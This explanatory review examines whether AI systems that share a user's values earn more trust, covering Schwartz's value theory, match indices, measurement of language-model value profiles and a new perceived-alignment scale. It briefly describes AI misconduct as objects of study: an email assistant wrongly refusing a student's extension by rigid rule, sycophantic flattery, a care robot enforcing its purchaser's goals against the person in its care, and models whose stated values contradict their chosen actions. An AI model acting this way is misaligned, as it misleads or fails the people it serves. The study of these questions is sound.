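# Does matching an AI system's values to its user's increase trust?

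## What it means to share a user's values and to be trusted

Value alignment, in artificial intelligence (AI) research, is the problem of getting a system to act in line with what people consider important. Researchers usually work on it for safety, but many designers also expect people to trust a system more, and to use it more willingly, if it shares their values. The idea comes from research on how people judge one another and institutions, and researchers have since tested it on advice-giving agents, self-driving cars, robots and chatbots. "Sharing values" and "trust" can each mean several things, though, and a study may find an effect under one meaning and none under another.

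Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty with a case in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. A digital assistant answers a university teacher's mail while the teacher is away. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The teacher values consistency and has turned down such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal in the teacher's name and cites the rules. The teacher would have granted the extension, because in an emergency care for the student outweighs the rule. The assistant had the facts and the precedents but lacked the values behind the teacher's decisions.

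### Values, goals and preferences

A value is a broad aim, such as security, freedom or care for others, that guides a person's choices across many situations. Most people would endorse both consistency and care, so we learn little about someone from a list of the values they endorse. People differ in the order or weight they give to such aims, which is called their value profile. Value match is how closely a system's priorities agree with its user's. Studies also call it value similarity, congruence or alignment.

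Goals and preferences are more specific than values, but researchers often use the three terms interchangeably, as McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) found when they reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They propose distinguishing the terms by how abstract they are. Values are the most general. A goal applies a value to a particular context, as when the teacher's concern for fairness leads to the goal of treating all extension requests alike. A preference ranks the options at hand, such as granting or refusing this request.

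Two parties can agree on what to do but hold different values. Through a year of routine requests, the teacher and the assistant would both have preferred to refuse. But the teacher refused out of fairness to students who had met the deadline, and was ready to give care more weight once the stakes rose, while the assistant weighed only precedent. The sent mail would not have revealed this difference. McKinlay and colleagues likewise note that someone who audits goals will not necessarily see which values led to them. Parties who share values can also disagree about what to do. An assistant might weigh care against consistency exactly as the teacher does and still offer two weeks where the teacher would offer four, because it has less information about how long a thesis chapter takes.

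Preferences are much easier to collect than values, because researchers can simply ask people which of two answers they like better. Hegemann and colleagues cite a review of 94 alignment papers, 82% of which treated preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% of which neither defined nor described values. A system that has learned only from preferences may do well on familiar cases but fail on the first unusual one, as the student did.

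### One user, or people in general

Much of the writing on alignment is about people in general and which principles a system should follow when groups disagree. A system can match one user's values without being aligned in this broader sense. Suppose a teacher relaxes deadlines for students who share the teacher's politics. An assistant that matched this teacher's values perfectly would do the same, and the other students would have good reason to object.

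An AI system can also match the values of someone other than its user. In one scenario that Hegemann and colleagues showed participants, a medical care robot enforces health goals chosen by its purchaser, against the will of the person in its care. The robot's values match the purchaser's much better than the user's. Matching a population doesn't guarantee matching an individual either. Some tests compare the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with the spread of answers in an opinion survey. A model can score well on such a test and still answer very differently from any particular respondent.

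### Actual, stated and perceived match

Studies also differ in their source for the system's values. To assess an actual match, researchers measure the value profiles of both the user and the system and compare them. To assess a stated match, they compare the user's values with those that the system declares or that a description attributes to it. A perceived match is the user's own judgement of how far the system shares their values.

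The teacher's assistant can illustrate how stated, actual and perceived match differ. Suppose it said in its welcome message that it puts people before procedures. If the teacher cares about students, the stated match is high, but the actual match is low, as the refusal shows. The perceived match is also high until the teacher opens the sent folder, because it is based only on the welcome message.

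Language models may not act on the values they state. Plebe (2026), in *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, gave nineteen models a questionnaire on how readily they trust others, then had them decide in simulated settings whether to hand tasks to particular agents. The questionnaire answers did not predict the decisions. Llama-2-7B scored low on the questionnaire but delegated freely, and Qwen2.5-7B did the reverse. Readiness to trust is not a value in the sense used here, and both models are small and old. But Hegemann and colleagues cite ValueActionLens, a test of values themselves, in which models showed similar gaps between the values they stated and the actions they selected.

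Users can also fail to notice when an agent has been designed to share their values. *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021), an early test of the trust hypothesis, measured the values of 89 people and gave each of them five agents that advised them on a fictional hostage rescue. The first agent's advice promoted the participant's two top-ranked values, the second agent's promoted the values ranked third and fourth, and so on. Participants rated the second agent as more similar to themselves than the first. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, so its wording may explain this result. They also had to take their similarity questions from research on trust between people and institutions. A validated questionnaire for AI systems now exists, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale of Hegemann and colleagues.

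There is good reason to expect perceived match to have the closest link with trust. *The Value of Value Congruence* (Edwards and Cable, 2009) argues that because employees' attitudes are subjective, they should follow the organisation's values as the employees see them more closely than as managers or coworkers see them. Perceived match is subjective too, so users may credit a system with good values because they already trust it. Which came first cannot be determined from a correlation between ratings of trust and perceived match.

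### Trust and the things close to it

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's influential *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Risk is essential to this definition, so predictability is not enough. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment but won't make themselves vulnerable to it by reporting problems. The definition assumes a trustee that people see as having a will of its own, so applying it to software stretches it somewhat.

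| Term | Meaning | In the teacher's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | Willingness to depend on a system when it could let the user down | The teacher is comfortable letting the assistant answer students |
| Trustworthiness | The qualities of a system that would justify trusting it | The assistant would weigh an emergency as the teacher does |
| Reliance | What users do, as distinct from the trust they report | The teacher sends the assistant's drafts unread |
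| Appropriate trust | Trust that is high where the system deserves it and low where it does not | The teacher leaves room bookings to the assistant and answers hardship requests in person |
| Acceptance | Willingness to adopt or keep using a system | The teacher renews the subscription |

A teacher with three hundred unread messages may send an AI's draft replies without reading them, even if she doesn't trust them. Even when trust and reliance change together, they may not change by the same amount. In *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) had 152 students estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as fishing, mining and taking heroin, with advice from two human sources, one more accurate than the other. On a scale where 0.5 means equal trust in both, the students' trust in the more accurate source was 0.58 to 0.61 when inferred from their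 use of the advice, and 0.55 to 0.57 according to their own ratings. They relied on the more accurate source more than their ratings implied, although the ratings were also the noisier measure.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe two ways trust can be inappropriate. Under-trust wastes a useful system, and over-trust leads people to depend on a system where errors have serious consequences. If a value match raises trust in an experiment, that is therefore good only if the system deserved more trust than it was getting.

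### What a value match could give people to go on

Mayer and colleagues say people judge whether someone is trustworthy by three qualities. Ability is skill in the relevant domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person placing the trust, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is following principles that the person placing the trust finds acceptable.

Matching values are most directly related to integrity, which Mayer and colleagues note overlaps heavily with "value congruence" in an earlier model. But people can find principles acceptable without sharing them. The teacher, for example, may respect a colleague who ranks consistency above care. Matching values are less closely related to benevolence, since two people who both put personal success first may well be rivals. They are unrelated to ability, since an assistant that weighs everything as the teacher would can still misread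 a date.

People may still judge someone's competence by whether they trust that person's motives. Twyman and colleagues report that in a 2003 survey on electromagnetic fields, trust in the motives of those responsible directly affected judgements of their competence. The researchers who ran the survey thought that respondents knew too little about the risk to judge past performance and used motives instead. Twyman and colleagues found no such effect in their own experiment, where feedback showed the students how accurate each adviser was. If the survey researchers' explanation is right, users who cannot check a like-minded system's work are the most at risk of over-trusting it.

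Benevolence without integrity may not be enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues describe a capable manager who behaves badly towards others but keeps favouring one employee, even when this harms other people. They leave open whether the employee will trust this manager. The employee may wonder how long the favours will last. An assistant that takes its user's side against everybody else puts the user in a similar position. A sycophantic assistant, which tends to agree with or flatter its user rather than give accurate answers or good advice, may do the same.

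### Two theories of why a match should matter

Salient value similarity theory comes from research on trust in the people who manage risks, such as regulators of nuclear power. Few citizens can check a regulator's work, so they consider whether the regulator shares their goals. Twyman and colleagues summarise two studies by Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich in which people's trust in a nuclear waste agency correlated with their sense of shared values at 0.66 and 0.68. *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) surveyed students in Zürich and found that a model in which trust comes from shared values explained their views of pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener very well.

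Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context*, hold that people compare salient values, meaning those currently active in their minds, so the match that counts changes with the situation. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a client who cares more about cost than looks and trusts an architect who has shown the same priority. The architect's views on religious tradition, for example, should make no difference. Siegrist and colleagues also distinguish trust, which rests on similar values, from confidence, which rests on performance.

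Similarity-attraction theory comes from the social psychology of friendship and liking. In Donn Byrne's experiments, participants filled in an attitude questionnaire and later saw answers supposedly given by a stranger. Byrne had made up these answers to agree with the participant's to a chosen degree, and the more they agreed, the more the participant liked the stranger. The usual explanation is that people enjoy having their beliefs affirmed and associate that pleasant feeling with whoever agreed. Liking someone can then lead to trusting them.

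On the first theory, a match is evidence about future conduct, so the teacher expects a like-minded assistant to make acceptable choices when nobody is watching. Only values that bear on the task should then matter, and the effect should shrink once the user sees the system act against its declared values. On the second theory, a match makes the teacher like the assistant, and that liking leads to trust. An assistant that shares the teacher's taste in music should then gain some trust too, including trust with the thesis mail, and might keep it after a lapse.

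Existing results do not clearly separate the theories. Twyman and colleagues showed their students a photograph of each adviser along with the adviser's answers to five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". One adviser had given the same answers as the student, and the other had given the opposite answer to every statement. Shared answers raised trust regardless of the adviser's accuracy, as salient value similarity predicts. But students also placed more trust in advisers of their own sex and age group. Twyman and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that people of the same age and sex tend to have similar attitudes to risk, but a liking effect would produce the same result.

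Edwards and Cable compared the two routes using survey data from 918 employees of four organisations. Averaged over eight values, employees' own values and those they saw in the organisation had a standardised direct relationship of 0.36 with trust and 0.17 with liking among colleagues. Trust in turn had a relationship of 0.51 with job satisfaction, and liking had one of 0.19. Liking therefore played a minor part. Predictability also played little part, which is a problem for a simple version of the evidence theory. Shared values seem to have done more to assure employees that the organisation would not harm them than to help them predict what it would do. Trust also depended on more than agreement, since for five of the eight values it was higher when employee and organisation both cared a great deal about the value than when both cared little.

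These are correlations, a common weakness in the field. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviewed the research on trust in risk managers and concluded that most of it consists of surveys, which provide limited information about causes.

The theories may not carry over from people to machines. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) covers 162 studies in which people dealt either with an artificial agent or with a human who performed equally well. People found the agents less likeable and less competent than the humans but trusted them about as much. Lower liking should have reduced trust if trust comes mainly from liking, and lower perceived competence should have reduced it on almost any theory. Reported trust varied widely between studies, so the average may hide real differences in both directions.

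## Comparing a user's value profile with a system's

To compute how closely a user's values match a system's, researchers need to score both on the same list of values. Studies of AI systems often take that list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory also describes how the values relate to one another.

### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, derives ten basic values from three things everyone has to deal with: bodily needs, coordination with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups. The values are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation (novelty and excitement), self-direction (independent thought and action), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people one often meets), tradition, conformity, and security.

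Pursuing one value can help or hinder another. Someone set on personal success may neglect people who need help, so achievement tends to conflict with benevolence. Achievement fits well with power, because success often brings status. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting values far apart. Universalism and benevolence lie opposite power and achievement, and self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition. Samples from 67 countries show this basic structure, although people differ greatly in which values they put first.

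Most actions promote some values and conflict with others. In Schwartz's example, going to church might express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but conflict with hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. What a person does depends on how they weigh these values against each other, so researchers want to know the relative weight of each. Values that are close together on the circle, such as benevolence and conformity, can also conflict in a particular case. The teacher with the thesis request could not both help the student and follow the rules.

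Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales* that the values blend into one another, so researchers can divide the circle into as many as they find useful. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) divides it into nineteen and supports the division with data from 6,059 people in ten countries. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found the same nineteen values among 9,590 participants. The longer list splits conformity into two values, following rules and not upsetting people. On the list of ten, a teacher who bends rules but hates to offend anyone and a teacher who follows rules but offends people freely would both get a middling score for conformity.

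### The questionnaire, and why researchers centre the answers

Each item in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person in a sentence or two, for example "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and respondents rate how much that person is like them. The six answers run from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and researchers usually score them from 1 to 6. Respondents don't have to rate abstract words such as "equality", and they can recognise their values in a portrait even if they have never put them into words.

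The current version has 57 portraits, three for each of the nineteen values, and most people finish it in four to eight minutes. Three answers per value is not many, and Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.72, ranging from 0.48 to 0.84, where 1 means people answer all the items for a value consistently. This is good enough for studying groups, but one user's score on one value can be fairly inaccurate, which makes any match computed from it inaccurate too.

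People also use the scale differently. One teacher may give nearly every portrait a 5 or a 6, while another with the same priorities gives mostly 3s and 4s. Researchers therefore often centre the answers by subtracting each person's average from their scores. A centred score of +1 for benevolence means that the person rates benevolence one point above their average. Schwartz justifies the correction by arguing that trade-offs between values guide behaviour, so a questionnaire should measure each value's relative importance.

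However, centring can erase a real difference between people. Borg and Bardi (2016) argue in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that someone who rates all ten values low may simply care less about values as guides to living. Centring can also change results a good deal. They report that the correlation between valuing power and having an agreeable personality is −0.57 with centred ratings and −0.25 with raw ones. *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), the scoring manual for the current version, recommends centring for some analyses and not for others.

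The questionnaire also does not separate indifference from rejection, since "not like me at all" could mean either. Schwartz's older survey had a separate answer for rejection, "opposed to my values". The difference may matter for trust, because a user who detests the pursuit of power might want an assistant that shares the aversion rather than one that only ranks power last. *Does it take more than ideals?*, a study of 672 employees, argues that people and organisations can also be matched on what they both want to avoid.

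### Turning two profiles into one number

Suppose a user and two systems have these scores on four of the ten values:

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| System A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| System B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

System A scores each value two points lower than the user does, so the order of the values and the gaps between them are the same. System B gives self-direction and security the same scores as the user but rates power above benevolence, the reverse of the user's order.

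The most common indices give different answers about which system matches the user better. The correlation between the user's scores and A's is 1, while for B it is about −0.45, so A is a far better match by correlation. To get the distance between two profiles, we square the difference on each value, add up the squares and take the square root. A differs from the user by 2 on all four values, so its distance is √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4. B's distance is √(4 + 0 + 0 + 4), or about 2.8, which makes B the better match on this measure.

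Centring resolves the disagreement in this case. The user's average is 4.5 and A's is 2.5. Subtracting these averages gives both the scores 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so the distance between them is 0. B's average is the same as the user's, so its distance is still 2.8.

Correlation and centred distance are not interchangeable. A System C might score 4.8, 4.6, 4.4 and 4.2, perhaps as averages over repeated runs. It ranks the values in the same order as the user, and its correlation with the user is 1. But its scores barely differ from one value to the next, so its centred distance from the user is about 1.8.

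| Index | A | B | C | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 1 | −0.45 | 1 | Do the scores rise and fall together across the values? |
| Raw distance | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | Does each value get the same score from both? |
| Centred distance | 0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | Does each value get the same weight relative to the others? |

The centred distance seems the most useful of the three for an assistant that has to make trade-offs on the teacher's behalf. C would probably make the teacher's choice when all else was equal, but a small consideration could change that. Raw distance makes sense only if a low average is informative about the system, as Borg and Bardi think it can be about a person. A's low scores might mean that it gives all four values little weight, or only that it uses the scale cautiously.

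None of these indices accounts for where values sit on the circle. A system that swaps the user's scores for power and achievement, which are neighbours, can get the same result as one that swaps the scores for power and benevolence, which are opposites. The indices also count every value equally. If trust depends on the values that are active in a situation, as Siegrist and colleagues hold, a good match across nineteen values could hide a poor match on the two that matter when deciding whether to give a student an extension.

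### Which side deviates

Distance doesn't show whether the system scores a value higher or lower than the user does. If the user scores security at 6 and the system scores it at 4, the squared difference is 4, the same as if the scores were reversed. But a user may react very differently to a car that is more cautious than they are and one that is less cautious. Keeping the plus and minus signs does not solve the problem when researchers add up the differences, because they can cancel out. B is two points below the user on benevolence and two points above on power, so its signed differences add up to zero, the same total as a perfect match.

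Researchers who study the fit between people and organisations ran into this problem decades ago. The solution that Edwards (2007) explains in *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology* is to keep the two scores separate. Let *X* be the system's score on a value, *Y* the user's score and *Z* the user's trust. A study that uses the squared difference to predict trust assumes that

*Z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁(*X* − *Y*)²

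Multiplying out the bracket gives *b*₁*X*² − 2*b*₁*XY* + *b*₁*Y*². The equation therefore assumes that *X*² and *Y*² have equal effects, that the effect of *XY* is exactly twice as large with the opposite sign, and that *X* and *Y* have no effects of their own. Polynomial regression drops these assumptions and estimates each coefficient from the data:

*Z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*X* + *b*₂*Y* + *b*₃*X*² + *b*₄*XY* + *b*₅*Y*²

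If the squared difference is correct, the estimates will fit the pattern it requires, but Edwards notes that they usually don't. The equation describes a surface above a grid of system and user scores. Researchers can use this surface to see what happens when both scores are high, when both are low, and when either exceeds the other.

Edwards's own example concerns jobs. After interviews, 358 job seekers reported how much variety a job offered, how much they wanted and how satisfied they would be with it. The fitted equation was

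*Z* = 5.628 + 0.314*X* − 0.118*Y* − 0.145*X*² + 0.299*XY* − 0.102*Y*²

where *X* is the variety offered and *Y* the variety wanted, both counted from the middle of the scale. Take a job that offers one point more than the middle and a person who wants one point less. The predicted satisfaction is 5.51. Reverse the two scores and it falls to 4.65, although the difference is two points in both cases. People minded too little variety much more than too much. They were also happier with a match at the high end (5.88 when both scores are +1) than at the low end (5.48 when both are −1). A squared difference would have predicted the same satisfaction for both matches.

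A difference score would also have hidden Edwards and Cable's finding that a shared strong commitment to a value usually went with more trust than shared indifference to it. If the same holds for AI, users who care strongly about privacy should trust an assistant that shares their commitment more than indifferent users trust one that shares their indifference.

The method requires either a great many participants or a short list of values, because a study that included ten values at once would have to estimate fifty coefficients and an intercept. It also requires several systems with different value profiles. If everyone in a study uses the same assistant, *X* is the same for every participant, and no regression can separate the effect of the match from the effect of the user's own values. Even then, the surfaces can be hard to interpret. *Toward a Holistic Perspective of Congruence Research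 With the Polynomial Regression Model* (2022) urges caution about citing published polynomial regression studies as evidence that congruence matters, and researchers still disagree about how many of those studies are affected.

### Where a system's scores come from

Experimenters can set a system's value profile themselves, as Mehrotra and colleagues did when they wrote the advice for their hostage-rescue agents. They have to measure the profile if they use a language model that someone else trained.

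The simplest way is to give the model the questionnaire. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues (2024) tested Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way in August 2023. All four models have long since been replaced. The researchers gave each model the 57 portraits ten times, averaged and centred the scores, and compared the results with those of 53,472 people from 49 countries. All four models scored higher than people on universalism and self-direction, and lower on achievement, power and security. However, the researchers had asked each model to rate how well a portrait fitted the personality its creators had wanted it to have. The scores may therefore show what a model had learned about its creators' intentions, which is closer to a stated profile than to an actual one.

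*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) put similar questions to 112 people in seven countries and to five newer models, in settings such as healthcare and education. People often endorsed national security as a value, while the models largely rejected it. The study had only four participants for each country and setting, so its national comparisons are rough. It also compared models with groups' average answers, not with individual users.

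Researchers can also observe what a model chooses. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) did this with a test called ValueActionLens. It tested 56 values from Schwartz's theory in each of 132 settings, which combined twelve countries with eleven topics, such as work and religion. The model first rated how strongly it agreed or disagreed with a value. Separately, it chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. In one case, GPT-4o-mini was asked to answer as someone from Nigeria about health. It disagreed with "social power", but chose the action of a person who selects the family's health care provider and makes sure that everyone complies.

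Across seven models, the stated value and the chosen action disagreed in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases. Shen, Clark and Mitra's main score, the "alignment rate", makes the gap look much larger, ranging from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. It is an F1 score that here counts only agreement about which values to reject. If a model rejects five values out of a hundred when asked and five when choosing, with only one in common, its words and choices agree on 92 values, but its F1 score is 0.2. Since the models accepted most values, the percentage of mismatches is easier to interpret. ValueCompass uses the same score, so its highest average of 0.529 does not mean that the model agreed with people only about half the time.

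The wording of the task may account for some of the gap. The prompt asked which action was "more aligned with your value on" social power, and then defined social power. A model that rejects social power could easily read this as asking which action shows social power, and pick the domineering one. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. But the wording can't explain the whole gap, because in 903 of its 1,106 mismatches, Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed a value and then chose the action against it.

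### Values in real conversations

Scenarios written for a test may differ from what users ask of an assistant. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use of Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement and not just facts. A Claude model labelled the values that the assistant showed in each conversation, such as "patient wellbeing" or "historical accuracy". To protect privacy, it labelled users' values only when users had stated them outright. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

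The result was a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. These describe good service more than a view of life, and how often a value appears is not a measure of its weight. For example, an assistant may show professionalism in thousands of cover letters but abandon it immediately when someone's safety is at stake.

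Huang and colleagues also classified how the assistant responded to users' values. It supported them, strongly or mildly, in 42.7% of all conversations, acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6%, reframed them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. The remaining conversations showed no clear user values. When users did show clear values, the assistant supported them about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. Reframing, which meant accepting the user's concern but offering another way of looking at it, was especially common in conversations about mental health and relationships. Strong resistance usually came when users wanted harmful or unethical content and expressed values such as "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism".

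The assistant sometimes mirrored its user, which Huang and colleagues define as expressing the same value the user had. It did so in 20.1% of supportive exchanges and 15.3% of reframing ones, but in only 1.2% of those with strong resistance. They leave open whether mirroring is a suitable response or a form of sycophancy. Some of it must be harmless, since a user who asks for a clear summary should get a clear one.

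Mirroring complicates the idea of a match because part of the system's profile then comes from the user. An assistant that shows authenticity to people who prize authenticity, and efficiency to people who prize efficiency, will match each of them better than any fixed profile could. But that match would be weak evidence of how the assistant would act without cues from the user, such as when it answers a teacher's mail on its own.

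### Does a human questionnaire measure anything stable in a model?

There is some evidence that Schwartz's questionnaires measure people's values. Answers to items meant to measure the same value tend to correlate, the circular arrangement of values appears in many countries, and scores relate to behaviour such as voting, choice of university course and consumer purchases. Similar evidence is needed for a model's answers before anyone treats them as its values.

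There is some evidence that a model's value profile is stable. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues found that the four models they tested answered consistently over ten runs and under a slightly reworded prompt, though this is an easy test of stability. The models' profiles also strongly predicted their responses to mental health dilemmas that forced a choice between opposing values.

In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured models' values from the probability a model gave to each answer label, from how well it predicted the full text of each answer, and from what it wrote when asked. They then changed the prompts and the format of the options without changing the meaning. The results varied widely under all three methods, although they varied least when predicting the full text, and less in larger models. The measured values were also only weakly related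 to the actions the models preferred. The full-text method needs access to a model's probabilities, which the makers of closed chatbots do not fully provide, so researchers often have to rely on what the model writes.

Instability of this kind can reverse a match score. Suppose listing the answers in a different order lowers System B's score for power from 5 to 3. Its correlation with the user rises from −0.45 to 0.63, so its values now seem fairly similar to the user's instead of opposed to them. A shift in one score would matter less with nineteen values, but a change of format can shift many scores at once. Averaging over several versions of the prompt helps, and ValueActionLens and ValueCompass both averaged over eight, but the average can still hide how much the results vary between versions.

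Even a stable score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Huang and colleagues doubt that a model's score for "valuing hedonism" is informative, and participants in the ValueCompass study regarded wealth, ambition and enjoying life as irrelevant to AI. Hedonism could still matter in an assistant that plans holidays if the score reflected how much weight the assistant gave to the user's pleasure, but the questionnaire measures whether the respondent is like a person who wants to have a good time.

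For now, it seems safest to treat a questionnaire profile as a description of how one model answers under one set of prompts. A study of trust would do better to measure the system with the instructions and kind of task its users will see, report how much the scores change when the wording changes, and check those scores against the system's choices. Such a study would give the teacher's assistant a few dozen invented student requests, some routine and some desperate, and compare its replies with the ones the teacher would have sent.

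## Asking users whether a system shares their values and whether they trust it

Users never see a system's value profile, so they judge whether it shares their values from what it writes and does. Researchers have to ask users for that judgment, and until 2026 researchers either borrowed questions about human institutions or wrote their own.

### Six questions from risk research

The borrowed questions come from Earle and Cvetkovich's work on salient value similarity. Respondents answer on six seven-point scales, each running between two opposite descriptions. Twyman and colleagues list these pairs for an adviser: shares my values or has different ones; is in line with me or heading in the wrong direction; has the same goals or different goals; supports or opposes my views; acts as I would or against me; and thinks like me or unlike me. Mehrotra and colleagues took their questions from the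 Zürich survey by Siegrist and colleagues.

The questionnaire is short and can pick up large differences. Twyman and colleagues used it as a manipulation check, to test whether participants noticed the difference the experimenters meant to create. On average, students rated the adviser who shared their values 5.54 out of 7 and the one who did not 3.29.

Only the first of the six scales mentions values, though. An assistant could "act as I would" by refusing an extension request that the teacher would also refuse, but for a reason the teacher would find cold. People may also mean something other than closeness when they report similarity. *Are we on the same page?* (Palomo Vélez, Perlaviciute and colleagues, 2024) found that people saw more similarity with energy-sector institutions, and trusted them more, when they thought the institutions cared more about nature than they did, and also when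 they expected them to be less selfish than they were. A measure of the distance between two value profiles would count both cases as mismatches. Some respondents may therefore be reporting that an institution has good values, whether or not they share them.

### From 1,429 items to 13

In October 2026, Hegemann and colleagues published the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, the first validated questionnaire for AI systems in general that measures how well users think a system's values match their own. Yun and colleagues had already built a toolkit of exercises and interviews for exploring this perception, but it doesn't produce a validated score.

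Hegemann and colleagues collected 1,429 items from 79 questionnaires on related topics such as teamwork, cooperation and shared understanding. They reworded the items, partly with a language model, so that each could apply to any system. They removed repetitive and irrelevant items, which left 384, and then items that assumed a particular kind of interaction, such as chat, which left 274. Seven experts then rated how relevant each item was to perceived value alignment, and 106 items scored above the midpoint of the scale.

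Participants from the US and the UK next each rated one of six scenarios on all 106 items. The scenarios showed a self-driving car, a household robot, a photo editor, a travel-planning chatbot, a chatbot that voiced harmful ideas, and the care robot that put its purchaser's goals first. After dropping three items that barely correlated with the rest, the researchers ran an exploratory factor analysis, which identifies groups of items that people tend to answer similarly.

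Hegemann and colleagues used their judgement to settle on two groups. Two standard rules gave eight and six, but the statistical weight of the groups fell sharply after the second. They then kept only items that belonged clearly to one group, removing 32 that fitted neither well enough and 56 that fitted both, which left 15. The finished scale therefore divides cleanly partly because of how they chose the items.

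A confirmatory analysis then tested the two groups of items on new participants. Based on the results, the researchers dropped one redundant item and one weak one, and the remaining 13 fitted the two-group model well. The loadings in the table show how closely each item tracks its group, with 1 as the maximum.

| Item | Loading | In the short form? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Value understanding** | | |
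| The system understands how its actions affect me | 0.79 | Yes |
| The system is aware of the meaning in our interaction | 0.71 | |
| The system understands things as a human would | 0.77 | |
| The system can put itself in my shoes | 0.78 | |
| The system understands the world around us | 0.73 | Yes |
| The system and I have similar identities | 0.67 | |
| The system knows why I prefer a certain action | 0.70 | Yes |
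| The system was able to realize that we had different approaches to achieving the goal | 0.47 | |
| **Value manifestation** (all reversed) | | |
| The system prefers a different outcome than I do in this context | 0.69 | Yes |
| I was disappointed by how the system interpreted my input | 0.84 | |
| I reject the system's preferred action | 0.84 | Yes |
| The system led me away from what I wanted | 0.80 | Yes |
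| The outcome mismatched what I had aimed for in this task | 0.83 | |

Value understanding is the user's impression that the system grasps what matters to them. Value manifestation is the impression that its actions reflect this. Answers to the questions in each group are consistent, with reliabilities of 0.89 for understanding and 0.91 for manifestation. The weakest item, on recognising different approaches, comes from *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how cooperative an AI partner seems.

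The six-item form takes three items from each group. Its reliabilities are lower, at 0.79 and 0.84, but its overall score correlates with the long form's at 0.96. That correlation is somewhat inflated because the long form includes the same six items, and the researchers chose and tested those items using the same answers.

Hegemann and colleagues report slightly inconsistent sample sizes. For the first study, the abstract lists 607 participants, but the body of the paper lists 601 who finished. Removing 88 careless responses left 518, which implies a starting total of 606. For the second study, the abstract lists 259 participants, but excluding 41 of the 296 people who finished leaves 255. A separate analysis excluded 75 people, which should have left 221, but it included 225. Both of these gaps would close if 300 people had finished the second study. None of the differences is large enough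 to change the results.

The wording of the items is a bigger concern. All eight understanding items are positive statements and all five manifestation items are negative, so the two groups may partly reflect how people respond to positive and negative wording. Someone who tends to agree with any statement will score high on understanding and low on manifestation whatever the system did. The manifestation group originally had one positive item, about being able to influence the system's decisions, but the researchers dropped it because it was weak. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found two groups of items in an older trust questionnaire and could not rule out the same explanation.

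### Working out a score

Users answer each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreeing with a manifestation item is a complaint, so researchers reverse those answers by subtracting them from 6. They then average the items in each group and take the mean of the two averages:

overall score = (understanding + manifestation) / 2

Suppose the assistant tells the teacher that it knows how much students matter to her, and then refuses the extension. She averages 4 on the understanding items and 4 on the manifestation items, but the manifestation average becomes 2 after reversal. Her overall score is (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. Averaging all 13 items together would have given 3.2, because there are more understanding items than manifestation ones.

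The teacher feels understood but rejects what the system did, which a score of 3 doesn't show. A colleague whose assistant granted the right extensions without seeming to know why might give it 2 for understanding and 4 for manifestation, which also averages 3. Hegemann and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both parts. The teacher's assistant may need better judgement, or only permission to depart from the rules, while the colleague's may need to explain its decisions better. Researchers have no norms yet for what counts as a high score, so a 3 is informative only in comparison with another system, another version or an earlier date.

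### A careful car and the wrong London

Hegemann and colleagues checked that the scale registers differences in behaviour by showing people a better or worse version of the same system. In one pair of videos, a self-driving car turned left across traffic, either after waiting for oncoming cars to stop or by making a risky manoeuvre. In the other pair, an AI travel agent was asked to plan a budget trip to London. One version chose London, England, as the user wanted, while the other chose London, Ontario, and ignored the request for low prices.

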